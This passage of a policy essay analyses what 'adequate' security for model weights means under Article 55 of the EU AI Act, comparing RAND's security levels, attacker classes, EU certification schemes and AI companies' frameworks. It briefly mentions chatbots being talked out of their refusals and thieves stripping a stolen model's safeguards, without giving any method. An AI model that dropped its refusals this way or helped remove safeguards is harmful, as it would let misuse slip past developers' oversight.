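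If a company followed RAND's SL3 benchmark in 2024 and has changed nothing since, defences that would "likely" have stopped a criminal syndicate then may not stop one now. One of the benchmark's suggestions, for example, is to install critical updates on production systems within seven days. That may have been quick enough when few criminals could turn an update into a working attack within a week. If a machine can do it in hours, the same schedule leaves the company exposed for most of the week after every critical update. One slow update would not be enough for a theft, because the attacker would still have to get past a second layer of security and a restricted interface to reach the weights.

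Faster updates would solve only part of the problem, because some attackers use flaws that have no fix yet, known as zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Google's count does not show how many AI found. Attackers can also buy the ability to exploit zero-days. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in 2025, for the first time since Google began tracking, commercial surveillance companies accounted for more of the attributed zero-day use than traditional state espionage groups did. These companies sell to governments, so a state no longer needs a first-rate intelligence agency to carry out attacks at that level.

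Otto, however, notes that the new tools are noisy and leave plenty of traces, and that most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that followed one pair of updates in October did not work. *Sovereign by necessity* also argues that AI exploits existing gaps and "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Good hygiene does not remove flaws that nobody knows about, so the AI-developed zero-day makes this less reassuring, though defenders use AI too.

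Supporters of the levels reply that a level defined by its outcome becomes more demanding as attackers improve. SL3 means enough protection to stop a syndicate with its current abilities, so a company has to keep updating its measures. This works only if OC3 means ten professionals with current tools. A company could then fall out of compliance without changing anything, for example when someone publishes a better model for hacking. If OC3 instead means what ten professionals could do in 2024, the requirement stays stable but stops fewer and fewer real criminals.

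RAND's definitions fit either a fixed or a moving standard, so a legal text would have to choose. A moving standard suits the purpose of Article 55 better, and a duty to follow the state of the art changes over time in much the same way. The AI Office could make a moving standard fairer by regularly publishing estimates of what each class of attacker can do and by giving companies time to adapt.

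### Harms other than theft

A company could protect its weights perfectly and still fall short of its duty, because recital 115 covers more than the weight theft that RAND's 2024 levels address. *Sovereign by necessity* does not discuss the levels, but it supports this objection by arguing that much of the near-term cyber risk from AI comes from how companies contain and deploy their models. Its main example is the Hugging Face incident, which involved a kind of failure that levels for weight theft do not measure. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards and wrongly believed that their test environment was isolated.

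Sabotage also calls for somewhat different defences. For example, SL4's limit on outgoing data hinders a thief trying to take out terabytes, but not a saboteur trying to send in a small change. The limit also does not protect research secrets.

The attacker classes are more adaptable than the security levels because they describe an attacker's resources, not the attacker's goals. A regulator could require that an OC3 attacker would probably fail to steal the weights, alter them or learn the company's methods. RAND has already reused the classes this way for algorithmic insights.

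Attacker levels are less useful for assessing protection against misuse through ordinary access. A patient amateur with no budget may find the wording that gets a chatbot to drop its refusals, so an attacker's resources are a poor predictor of success. Article 55 has separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which cover much of this problem. A level for weight theft can therefore define only part of what "adequate" means.

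### One label for many defences

An attacker needs only one way in, and a label such as "SL3" does not show where it might be. If nine independent routes lead to the weights and a company has a 95% chance of blocking each, an attacker who can try all nine still has about a 37% chance of finding at least one open.

The weak point may also be somewhere nobody thinks to look. RAND gives the example of LastPass, which stores people's passwords. Its breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had become available.

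Labels are especially uninformative when companies assign them to themselves. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter about the safety practices of AI companies, criticised Google DeepMind for recommending controls "generally aligned" with RAND's levels. It found "no details or other reasons to think the security plans are credible". According to a passage quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the controls align with RAND's "security goals and principles" and not its benchmarks. That is a legitimate way to use the levels, but it prevents outsiders from checking the company's claim against RAND's list.

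The definition covers weak points in principle. If a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected server, the system would probably not stop a syndicate, so it would not meet SL3, however good its other defences. But the company may not know about the server. The AI Office could ask for a separate rating for each of RAND's nine categories of attack and treat the lowest as the overall level. A company would then have to assess its defences against bribery, for example, and could not make up for weak ones with excellent encryption.

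### What critics would use instead

Critics of a legal test based on levels have several alternatives, but an assumption about attackers enters each of them somewhere.

| Test | What an inspector checks | Where the attacker comes in | What happens when attackers improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker level | Whether the defence would probably stop the named class | In the legal requirement | The required protection rises, unless the law fixes the class at 2024 abilities |
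| List of controls | Whether the company has each measure | In the drafters' choice of measures | Nothing, until someone revises the list |
| Documented risk process | Whether the company assessed its risks and acted on the results | In the company's risk assessment | The company should respond at its next review |
| Reasoned argument for each model | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | In the premises of the argument | The argument fails if a premise is no longer true |

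A list of controls offers the most certainty, because an inspector can see whether a company encrypts its weights without predicting the outcome of an attack. But Herley's argument is even more damaging to lists than to levels. A new attack can justify adding a measure, whereas no observation can justify removing one, because nobody can observe that systems without it are secure. Lists therefore tend to grow, and nobody can reliably rank the items on them. RAND's experts similarly agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones provided the most protection.

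A list can also start from a named attacker. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an "overlay" that sets out what a company needs, beyond existing high-security baselines, to stop OC5 operations. Even a list that names no attacker depends on an assumption about who the attacker is. Regular searches for hidden listening devices make sense if the drafters are worried about spies, but would waste money against amateurs.

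A documented risk process requires a company to identify its risks, choose measures and keep records. It adapts well to different companies, and inspectors can check that the company did the work. But RAND points out that a company can follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure. A company also cannot estimate the risk of theft without considering who might attempt it. The final Code largely relies on a documented risk process, and its Security Goal requires the company to write down who those attackers might be.

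The company's remaining option is to argue, with evidence, that its protection is enough for a particular model. Google DeepMind's framework contains a short argument of this kind, which Stelling and colleagues quote. It recommends SL2 for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on the grounds that those who would gain most from this help are unlikely to be as capable as OC3 thieves.

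The argument depends entirely on assumptions about attackers, but they are explicit, so a reviewer can challenge them. The reviewer might ask whether AI agents have since made those people better at stealing, or whether a syndicate could steal the model and sell it to them. But the AI Office would have to assess a different argument from every provider. It could compare the arguments more easily if all providers described attackers in the same terms. RAND's classes would allow this even if no law required a particular level.

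## What "adequate" means in EU security law

Views on RAND's levels differ first over what "adequate" means. It could require a result, meaning that a provider must be able to stop certain attackers, or it could require reasonable effort, which a provider can defend by pointing to the risk, the cost and what other companies do. No court has interpreted Article 55(1)(d) yet, so the answer has to come from the usual methods of EU interpretation and from related laws.

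The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different part of the Code, sets out those methods of interpretation. A lawyer starts with the ordinary meaning of the text, then considers the surrounding provisions and related laws, and then the purpose. The general principles of proportionality and *effet utile* also apply. *Effet utile* favours readings that make a rule effective.

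### A result, but not a guarantee

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to "ensure" protection, and the French and German texts use equally strong verbs ("garantissent" and "gewährleisten"). "Ensure" normally signals a duty to achieve a result, which lawyers in many European countries distinguish from a duty to make an effort.

The required result, though, is a level of protection, not the absence of theft. A company breaches the duty if its protection is weak, however hard it tried, but it may have complied even if a thief gets through strong protection. RAND's levels also allow for some successful attacks, since an SL3 system only has to be "likely" to stop the attackers that level covers. The verb is therefore compatible with an attacker-based test but does not require one.

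*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares "adequate" in Article 55 with "appropriate" in Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that assesses creditworthiness. The Cambridge Dictionary defines "adequate" as enough for a particular purpose and "appropriate" as right for a particular situation. On these definitions, Article 55 might require only a minimum that is good enough, while Article 15 might require a specific, higher level. A possible reason for the difference, according to the paper, is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that its provider can hardly identify every risk.

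That reason is weak for theft, because the weights are the same file whatever customers use the model for. It would also be odd if a model that could cause large-scale harm needed less protection than a program that ranks loan applicants.

Nolte and colleagues also set out the opposite reading, that the two words mean the same thing, and the evidence for it is better. One sentence in Recital 115 refers to "adequate" solutions that are "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks. Several language versions also use the same word in both articles. The Council of the EU's French text requires "un niveau approprié" in each, and its German text requires "ein angemessenes Maß". According to Nolte and colleagues, the Spanish and Italian versions make no distinction either.

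This matters because all language versions of EU law are equally authentic, and the Court of Justice does not let a nuance in one version override the others. The translators do not seem to have treated "adequate" as a technical term. For the "alternative adequate means of compliance" in Article 55(2), the French text again has "appropriés", but the German text switches to "geeignete" (suitable). The French drafters could have used "adéquates", as they did in Article 9 for measures against risks that a provider cannot eliminate.

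The German text uses "angemessen" both for "adequate" and in its phrase for "proportionate", for example where Article 56 requires the measures in a code of practice to be proportionate to the risks. A German-speaking judge would find it hard to read "ein angemessenes Maß" ("an adequate level") as the bare minimum. "Adequate" therefore most likely means protection that matches the risk.

### What the rest of the Act adds

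If "adequate" means the same as "appropriate", the rules on high-risk systems offer some guidance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes recital 74, under which the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider does not have to resist every attack, because nobody can foresee all of them and attackers keep adapting. But the remaining risk must be acceptable.

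*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides "appropriate" into effectiveness and proportionality. A measure has to reduce the risk, and the reduction has to justify the burden. The paper borrows a test from safety engineering, under which a company keeps reducing a risk until the burden of the next step would grossly outweigh its benefit. A provider that does the bare minimum while its competitors do more may fall short. The standard rises as technology improves, but regulators should not expect what nobody can do yet.

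On this reading, the AI Office could expect a provider to keep up with its competitors' established practice, but it could hardly fine a provider for lacking SL5.

The comparison with Article 15 has limits. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 15 concerns how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, not theft or copying of the model. Nolte and colleagues read the article more broadly and count the theft of weights among the attacks it covers. A general-purpose model also has no single intended purpose against which to judge its security.

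Article 56, on codes of practice, is more relevant because it deals with the same systemic risks as Article 55. The measures in a code must be proportionate to those risks and take their severity and probability into account. The article does not mention attackers or cost, but any estimate of the probability of a theft depends on an assumption about the attackers.

The purpose of the duty supports this. Recital 115 concerns systemic risks from malicious use and attacks. Protection that stops only people who could never cause large-scale harm would achieve very little, and a court applying *effet utile* would reject it. The EU Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity, which Nolte and colleagues quote, also covers "other persons affected by cyberthreats", so a company cannot consider only its own losses. However, the AI Act is also meant to support innovation, so its purpose does not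 justify every conceivable precaution.

### Cost and the state of the art in neighbouring laws

Three other EU laws contain general security duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations that handle personal data. The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements and will apply in full from December 2027, according to Garberding (2026), in *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?*

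| Provision | Required level | Names cost? | Names the state of the art? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Adequate | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate | No | Yes, through Article 8 and recital 74 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Appropriate to the risk | Yes | Yes |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Appropriate to the risks | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Appropriate, based on the risks | No | Only for particular measures, such as encryption |

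*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls "appropriate" in Article 15 weaker than "state of the art" and inconsistent with NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. The contrast seems overstated, because both laws also require an appropriate level of security, and under NIS2 the state of the art is one of the factors that determine what is appropriate.

One could argue that the legislators left cost out of Article 55 on purpose. They had used the formula that mentions cost in the GDPR in 2016 and in NIS2 in 2022, but did not use it in 2024. On this reading, a provider could not defend weak protection by saying that better protection was too expensive.

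The type of law makes this argument more plausible. A hospital or a tax office must keep handling personal data, so the law has to make some allowance for what it can afford. Product law differs because a manufacturer that cannot afford to make its product safe can keep it off the market. The Cyber Resilience Act is a product law, and its general requirement does not mention cost either. The AI Act largely takes the same approach, and an AI company can likewise delay or withhold a model.

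But an article's silence is weak evidence, because proportionality binds the Commission whether or not the article mentions it. A demand with an enormous cost and a tiny benefit would be unlawful anyway. The Court of Justice has also been cautious about a similar duty in workplace safety. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure their workers' safety and health, and the article imposing this duty does not mention cost. The Commission sued the United Kingdom for limiting the duty to what was "reasonably practicable", a test that weighs cost against risk. In 2007, the Court dismissed the case (C-127/05) because the Commission had not shown that the limit breached the directive.

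The most defensible position is probably that cost can affect how a provider reaches an adequate level of protection but cannot by itself lower that level. A provider may choose the cheaper of two equally protective measures, and may leave out an expensive measure that hardly reduces the risk. But a start-up cannot use its limited funds to justify weaker protection for a dangerous model. NIS2 is more lenient on this point because it expressly makes an organisation's size relevant.

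### Whether a theft proves a breach

On 15 July 2019, the media reported that someone had broken into the computer systems of Bulgaria's national tax agency. Personal data on millions of people had appeared online, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023). One of those people sued the agency for compensation, and the case led to the Court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements.

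The Court ruled on 14 December 2023. According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a note on the case, the ruling's two main points are that a breach does not in itself show that the security measures were inappropriate, and that the organisation that held the data has to prove that they were appropriate.

According to ICLR, a publisher of law reports, national courts must examine the substance of an organisation's security measures, looking at what they were, how the organisation applied them, and what practical effect they had on security. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) notes that the organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures, and that an expert's opinion is not always necessary or sufficient as proof.

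The rule that a breach does not by itself prove inadequate security should carry over to Article 55 almost unchanged. The rule follows from the idea that the law requires organisations to manage risks rather than eliminate every risk, and recital 115 approaches security the same way. It also fits RAND's definition of SL4, which allows for some successful thefts.

A theft would still be evidence of inadequate protection. The strength of that evidence would depend on the attacker's resources, even if no rule mentioned them. If a lone amateur had copied the weights, the provider would struggle to explain how its protection had been adequate, but the theft would show much less if a leading intelligence service had spent two years on the operation.

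The requirement to examine the substance should also apply here. A consultant's certificate that a provider has reached SL3 would have roughly the same standing as an expert's opinion in the Bulgarian case. It would be useful, but the AI Office or a court could reject it.

Who bears the burden of proof under the AI Act is less certain. According to ICLR's summary, the Court derived the burden from three articles of the GDPR, and the AI Act has no general equivalent for model providers. Article 55(2) still requires a provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard to "demonstrate" other means of compliance, and a provider that follows the Code has to justify its security in its Model Report, so both have to make their case first.

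But the Bulgarian case was a claim for damages, whereas the AI Office would be seeking a fine. An authority seeking a fine normally has to prove the infringement, and under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. So the provider would have to explain its security, and the AI Office would have to show why the explanation fails.

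It is difficult for the AI Office to show that a provider's protection is inadequate when the company holds most of the evidence and "adequate" has no reference point. An accepted scale would help. The AI Office could show, for example, that a provider lacked several measures that specialists consider necessary against criminal syndicates, and the provider would then need a convincing answer.

### Attacker levels that EU law already uses

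RAND's scale comes from a private American organisation, but EU law already grades security partly by the attackers it must withstand. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for certifying technology products, services and processes at three assurance levels. The "basic" level addresses known basic risks. "Substantial" also covers attacks by people with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. A review of technical documents can be enough for "basic", while "high" requires penetration tests of resistance to skilled attackers.

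The first certification scheme under the Act, EUCC, makes these descriptions more precise. Evaluators rate an attack by how much time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it the attacker needs. RAND defines its classes by much the same factors.

The legislators linked this framework to the AI Act, but only for high-risk systems. As Nolte and colleagues explain, a system with a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. Recital 77 also lets some high-risk systems comply by meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 55 has no such link. The simpler explanation is that the rules on general-purpose models came late, since the Commission's first draft of the AI Act did not address these models, though the legislators may instead not have wanted certificates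 to settle what is adequate for a model.

Certificates of this kind would also be an imperfect fit because they show how thoroughly an evaluator has tested a product, but little about the security of the company that uses it. For example, an engineer at a company that uses certified chips could still be bribed to leak model weights. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would narrow this gap by allowing organisations to certify their overall security. The descriptions of the three levels above follow the 2019 Act.

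### The other SL scale

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations. It also has security levels abbreviated SL. Its SL1 protects against casual or accidental misuse. SL2 protects against deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources, SL3 against sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and specialist skills, and SL4 against sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and high motivation.

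The standard distinguishes three kinds of security level. The target level is what the owner decides a part of the plant needs after assessing the risks. The capability level is what a component can provide when configured properly. The achieved level is what the finished installation actually provides. A plant could have a target of SL3 and buy components capable of SL3, yet achieve only SL1 because someone left a default password in place.

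The same distinction would be useful for AI companies. A Security Goal under the Code is a target, while compliance with Article 55 depends on what the company has achieved. A company that describes its security as "aligned" with SL3 could mean that it is aiming for SL3 or that it has reached it.

IEC 62443 also rates seven kinds of protection separately, including access control, confidentiality and restrictions on data flow. An owner can set different targets for different parts of a plant. This is an established answer to the objection that a single label doesn't show how strong each defence is. A regulator could likewise require more protection against copying the weights than against interruptions to the service.

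No official conversion between the three scales exists, but their definitions correspond roughly as follows:

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Cybersecurity Act | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic to substantial | SL2 |
| SL2 | Lone professionals | Substantial | SL2 to SL3 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | High | SL3 |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | High | SL4 |
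| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | High, in name only | SL4, in name only |

The entries for SL5 need the most caution because, although an OC5 attacker has "significant" resources, no ordinary certification test imitates one. Of the three scales, RAND's is the most useful at the top, where it separates criminals from states and routine state operations from exceptional ones. Its definition of SL3 also includes insiders, who do not appear in the level definitions of the other two scales. Because "SL3" means different things on the two SL scales, any legal text that used the term would have to specify which scale it meant.

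### Four ways to use a level

The existing text best supports using a level to describe the risk. Protection has to match the risks, including theft of the model. "An OC3 attacker would probably succeed" is a much more useful statement about that risk than "the risk of theft is moderate". A provider could use the scale this way in its Model Report, and the AI Office could use it in a request for information, without any change to the law. The attacker class would inform the judgement about adequacy but not settle it.

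A level could also serve as evidence of the state of the art. Article 55(1)(d) does not contain that phrase, but the Code does, and Teichmann's account of "appropriate" relies on it heavily. The state of the art lies somewhere between common practice and the research frontier. The SL3 benchmark is fairly good evidence of it because specialists largely agreed on its contents, and leading developers seem to be at or near that level. The SL4 benchmark is weaker evidence, and SL5 is still at the research frontier. A court would have to consider how far attackers and defences have advanced since 2024.

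Providers would probably gain most from a safe harbour, under which a company that had reached a certain level could not be in breach. The Act currently offers little basis for this. A provider gains a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself under Article 41. RAND's report is neither, though a future standard or specification could adopt its levels. The presumption would then cover only protection against theft.

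In the meantime, the AI Office could publish guidance that it will normally accept a given security level for a given kind of model. An EU institution that publishes such guidance cannot depart from it in a particular case without good reasons, so a provider that relied on it would have some protection. The Court of Justice could still interpret Article 55 differently.

A fixed minimum for every provider has the weakest support in the text. If adequacy depends on the circumstances and the risks, a provider must be able to argue that its own model needs less. EU law also requires that a company can foresee which conduct is punishable, so if the AI Office first announced an SL3 minimum in a decision fining a company, that company would have a good chance of getting the fine overturned.

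A weaker, rebuttable version of the minimum is easier to defend. Every systemic-risk model has high-impact capabilities by definition, so the AI Office could presume that criminals would want to steal it and that its provider needs protection close to SL3. A provider with weaker protection would then have to show why its model is an exception, for instance because anyone can already download a better one. This would keep the individual assessment that the wording requires.

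## Matching the level to the model

If "adequate" means protection that matches the risk, a company may have to protect two of its models at different levels. Someone then has to decide which level each model needs, and EU law has a general test, proportionality, for whether a requirement goes too far.

### The proportionality test

The Court of Justice asks whether a burden that an EU authority imposes can achieve its aim, whether a lighter one would achieve it just as well, and whether the burden's disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim. The Court put the test in roughly this form in 1990 in *Fedesa* (C-331/88), a case about a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals.

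Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act applies the same idea to codes of practice, whose measures must be proportionate to the systemic risks. A recital of the Code, in Zacherl's edition, ties proportionality to the risks "at the relevant points along the entire model lifecycle". The right level for a model can therefore change over time.

The test makes most sense when applied one level at a time. SL4 prevents far more harm than no security at all, but a company at SL3 has already prevented much of that harm. Only the additional harm that SL4 prevents can justify its extra burden over SL3.

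Moving from SL3 to SL4 achieves its aim only if a state would otherwise be likely to steal the model and could use it to do serious harm that it could not do without the model. The move achieves little if a competitor keeps an equally good model at SL2, since the state can steal that one instead. A company could also propose a less burdensome measure, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, adopting only SL4's limit on outgoing data, or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The AI Office would then have to explain why the proposed measure would not work as well.

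Comparing harm and cost is the hardest part, because nobody has good figures for the probability or the damage. The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. So a provider can't treat the lack of recorded thefts as proof that the risk is negligible, but it still needs to compare harm and cost. Teichmann reads the Act as combining precaution with proportionality, with bans on a few intolerable uses of AI and graded duties for the rest.

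Companies that follow the Code are already largely committed to SL3 rather than SL2. Measure 6.1 refers to "non-state external threats", which the Code's glossary defines almost exactly as RAND defines an OC3 syndicate, with the budget in euros. The glossary's examples of insiders include senior managers, senior researchers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. A Security Goal that covers only opportunistic hackers and disgruntled junior staff therefore falls short of the Code.

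### Four ways to choose a level

Most schemes start with what the model can do. The Code encourages this by requiring providers to define measurable capability tiers for each of its four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Testers can check a capability before release, and a company can prepare for the next tier. But a model's capabilities are a poor guide to who would steal it. A model that helps a science graduate make a known poison is most useful to people who could not break into an AI company, whereas one that can replace a world-class weapons scientist is useful to a well-funded programme that perhaps could.

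A level could instead depend on how much the model is worth to an attacker, which is a better guide to who will try to steal it and how hard. For instance, a model that speeds up AI research needs protection from states even if it is no use to a terrorist. But a model can be valuable to a thief without posing any systemic risk. One that designs excellent advertising might be worth a fortune to a rival, but Article 55 is not there to protect trade secrets. AI companies and the AI Office would also find it hard to judge a model's value to a foreign state, because the people who know most about what such states want tend to work for intelligence services.

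The security level could also depend on the model's lead over the best model that anyone can download. If a downloadable model can do the same things, theft adds little danger, so a longer lead justifies more protection. Of the four approaches, only this one measures what a theft would change. But nobody knows how long a lead will last until it is over. The approach also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone, because each powerful model published weakens the case for protecting the others.

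Provider size is a poor guide to the security level, since a thief gains just as much from a small company's model as from a large company's. But compliance is a heavier burden for smaller companies, so under the Code they may put less detail in their Model Reports, give oversight of risk to a single board member rather than a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with some monitoring duties. None of these concessions lowers the security that Commitment 6 requires. This seems right, because it saves small companies paperwork without making their models easier to steal.

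The first three approaches address different parts of the same question. Capability shows how much harm a stolen copy could do, value to an attacker shows who is likely to try to steal the model, and the lead shows how long the theft would matter.

### How companies pair capabilities with levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has the most explicit pairings of security levels with models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar table. According to Anthropic's website, version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template based mainly on the Code, has a third set of pairings. Its August 2025 version names a RAND level for cyberattacks.

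| Source | What the model can do | Security it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Help actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | Level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Level 2+ |
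| Google DeepMind | Speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 |
| Anthropic | Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 |
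| Anthropic | Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including in AI | Roughly SL4 |
| METR | Carry out damaging cyberattacks alone, for no more than human experts would cost | SL3 |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree about full automation of AI research but disagree about much of the rest. Anthropic separates known weapons from new ones and recommends far more security for the new ones, because the people who could use a model's help with new weapons have money and staff. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for new weapons.

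The choice of level depends heavily on judgement, as the recommendations for models capable of cyberattacks show. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want such a model, but it recommends only Level 2+, arguing that defenders can automate too and society can adapt. METR's template specifies SL3 before a company develops a model that succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take a typical expert eight hours. An example in the third draft of the Code specified SL4, though for a more powerful model. Google DeepMind's reasoning is fair, but it depends on defenders keeping up, and some, such as a hospital with old software, may not.

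Google DeepMind recommends SL3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI research, because a thief could use a model with this capability to develop more powerful ones quickly. It does not recommend SL4 at that stage because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief.

#### Recommendations and promises

None of the SL4 entries commits a company to reaching that level. Google DeepMind writes that the whole field must adopt SL4, and that its recommended levels otherwise have "limited social utility". It may also accept a lower level if other companies protect similar models no better, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column from its recommendations for the industry. For the risk of new biological weapons, it promises protections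 at least as strong as its current ones. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects but no particular security level.

Anthropic's old policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some of the commitments in that policy make sense only if its competitors match them.

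The argument has some force, but it also supports a legal duty, which would bind Anthropic's competitors on the EU market too. If none of a provider's competitors has adequate security, the provider can't use their weakness as a defence.

OpenAI is harder to place. When Stelling and colleagues examined its framework in 2025, it detailed security measures for models with "High" capability but not for those with "Critical" capability, the tier above. The governance framework OpenAI published in May 2026 names no RAND level either.

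#### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave each security provision a score from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The researchers judged only what the documents promised, so a company with excellent security but a vague document would score badly.

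The overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. On security, the results varied much more:

- For stating how much security each capability requires, G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, and OpenAI 10%.
- For describing the actual measures, Amazon came first with 74%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40%, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver nothing.
- For evidence that the measures would be enough, Amazon again came first, with 50%. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

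Meta's two scores show that a company can set a clear target while saying almost nothing about how to reach it. No company showed that its pairings would keep the remaining risk below a limit it had set. Google DeepMind came closest because it gave reasons for each pairing, and RAND's levels helped by giving it a definite target to name.

The study discloses that SaferAI, where the researchers work, had helped G42 write the framework that scored 90%. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. The scores still suggest that the AI Office could not simply copy the industry's pairings into its guidance, because few companies have explained theirs.

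#### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

A pairing is only as reliable as the judgement that a model has reached the threshold, and recent events at Anthropic show how uncertain that judgement can be. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

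Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that two statements Anthropic issued a day apart in November can both be true. In the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing for investors, it said that the company itself had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

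Expected capabilities should count for more when choosing a security level, because a company can't build SL4 protections within a week of finding out that its new model needs them. Measure 6.1 of the Code also refers to expected capabilities. According to Anthropic's own table, the industry should now be at roughly SL4, but Anthropic's protections in August were mainly meant to stop criminals.

Outsiders with good access may also read the evidence differently from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the required level of security depended on that threshold, a disagreement like this would determine whether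 a company had to spend a great deal of money.

### The exemption for models that others have overtaken

Commitment 6 of the Code, which covers all of a provider's security measures, does not apply if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This is the Code's one firm rule about a model's lead over others.

The Code lets a provider build up protection in stages as a model improves, but has no stages for reducing it later. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and a better open model appears in October. In September, the company has to protect its weights against criminal syndicates and senior insiders, but in November it has no obligations under Commitment 6.

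Proportionality justifies some exemption, but not one this broad. Commitment 6 also covers unauthorised access, and an intruder may want to alter a model rather than copy it. If millions of people use an ageing model, a hidden change to its weights could harm them even if better models are freely available. The duty in Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the AI Office could still argue that a widely used model needs protection from tampering, but it would have trouble fining a company for relying on the Code's plain wording.

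#### Which capabilities count

The Code does not specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. For example, an open model might be better than a closed one at mathematics and programming but worse at virology. If the Code is read as comparing overall ability, the closed model is exempt. It could also be read as requiring the open model to be better at everything, which would make the exemption very rare. The most sensible reading is that the comparison covers the capabilities that could cause systemic risk, since the recitals call for an interpretation that focuses on those risks. The closed model would then still need protection because it is better at virology.

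The gap between closed and open models can be large on one task and small on another. In the July 2026 cyberattack simulation, the strongest closed models did far better than the open model Kimi K3. A provider therefore could not fairly claim the exemption for one of those closed models merely because Kimi K3 beat it on a general benchmark.

The Code has a much better test in Appendix 2, which lets a provider do less assessment if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The provider must run benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, and its model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The provider must also allow a margin for measurement error and know of no other reason for concern. The drafters did not apply this test to the exemption, but the AI Office could recommend it in guidance without changing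 the Code.

#### Which version counts

The glossary specifies that such comparisons concern a single version of each model, but not which version. A model in the middle of training may score worse than a free one. If that is enough for the exemption, the provider could leave an unfinished version of the world's best model unprotected, and a state with its own data centres could steal it and finish the training. It would be better to compare what a capable thief could make of each model with a modest amount of further work.

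Safeguards raise a similar problem. A closed model that refuses to discuss viruses would look less capable than an open one that answers, but a thief could remove the refusals. Testers should therefore compare both models without safeguards.

#### Who measures

In practice the provider makes the first comparison, and it has an interest in the result. The Code does not require an outside test or a separate notice to the AI Office. The provider must still submit a Model Report, and the AI Office could ask it to justify the exemption there. The AI Office can also run its own tests on the model.

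It is also unclear whether a stolen model that has been leaked counts as an open model. The text requires only that the weights be publicly available and doesn't mention whether their owner chose to publish them. If a thief put one company's best model online, the other companies could stop protecting anything weaker. That is harsh on the victim but probably correct as a matter of risk, because copies that people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

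### A worked example

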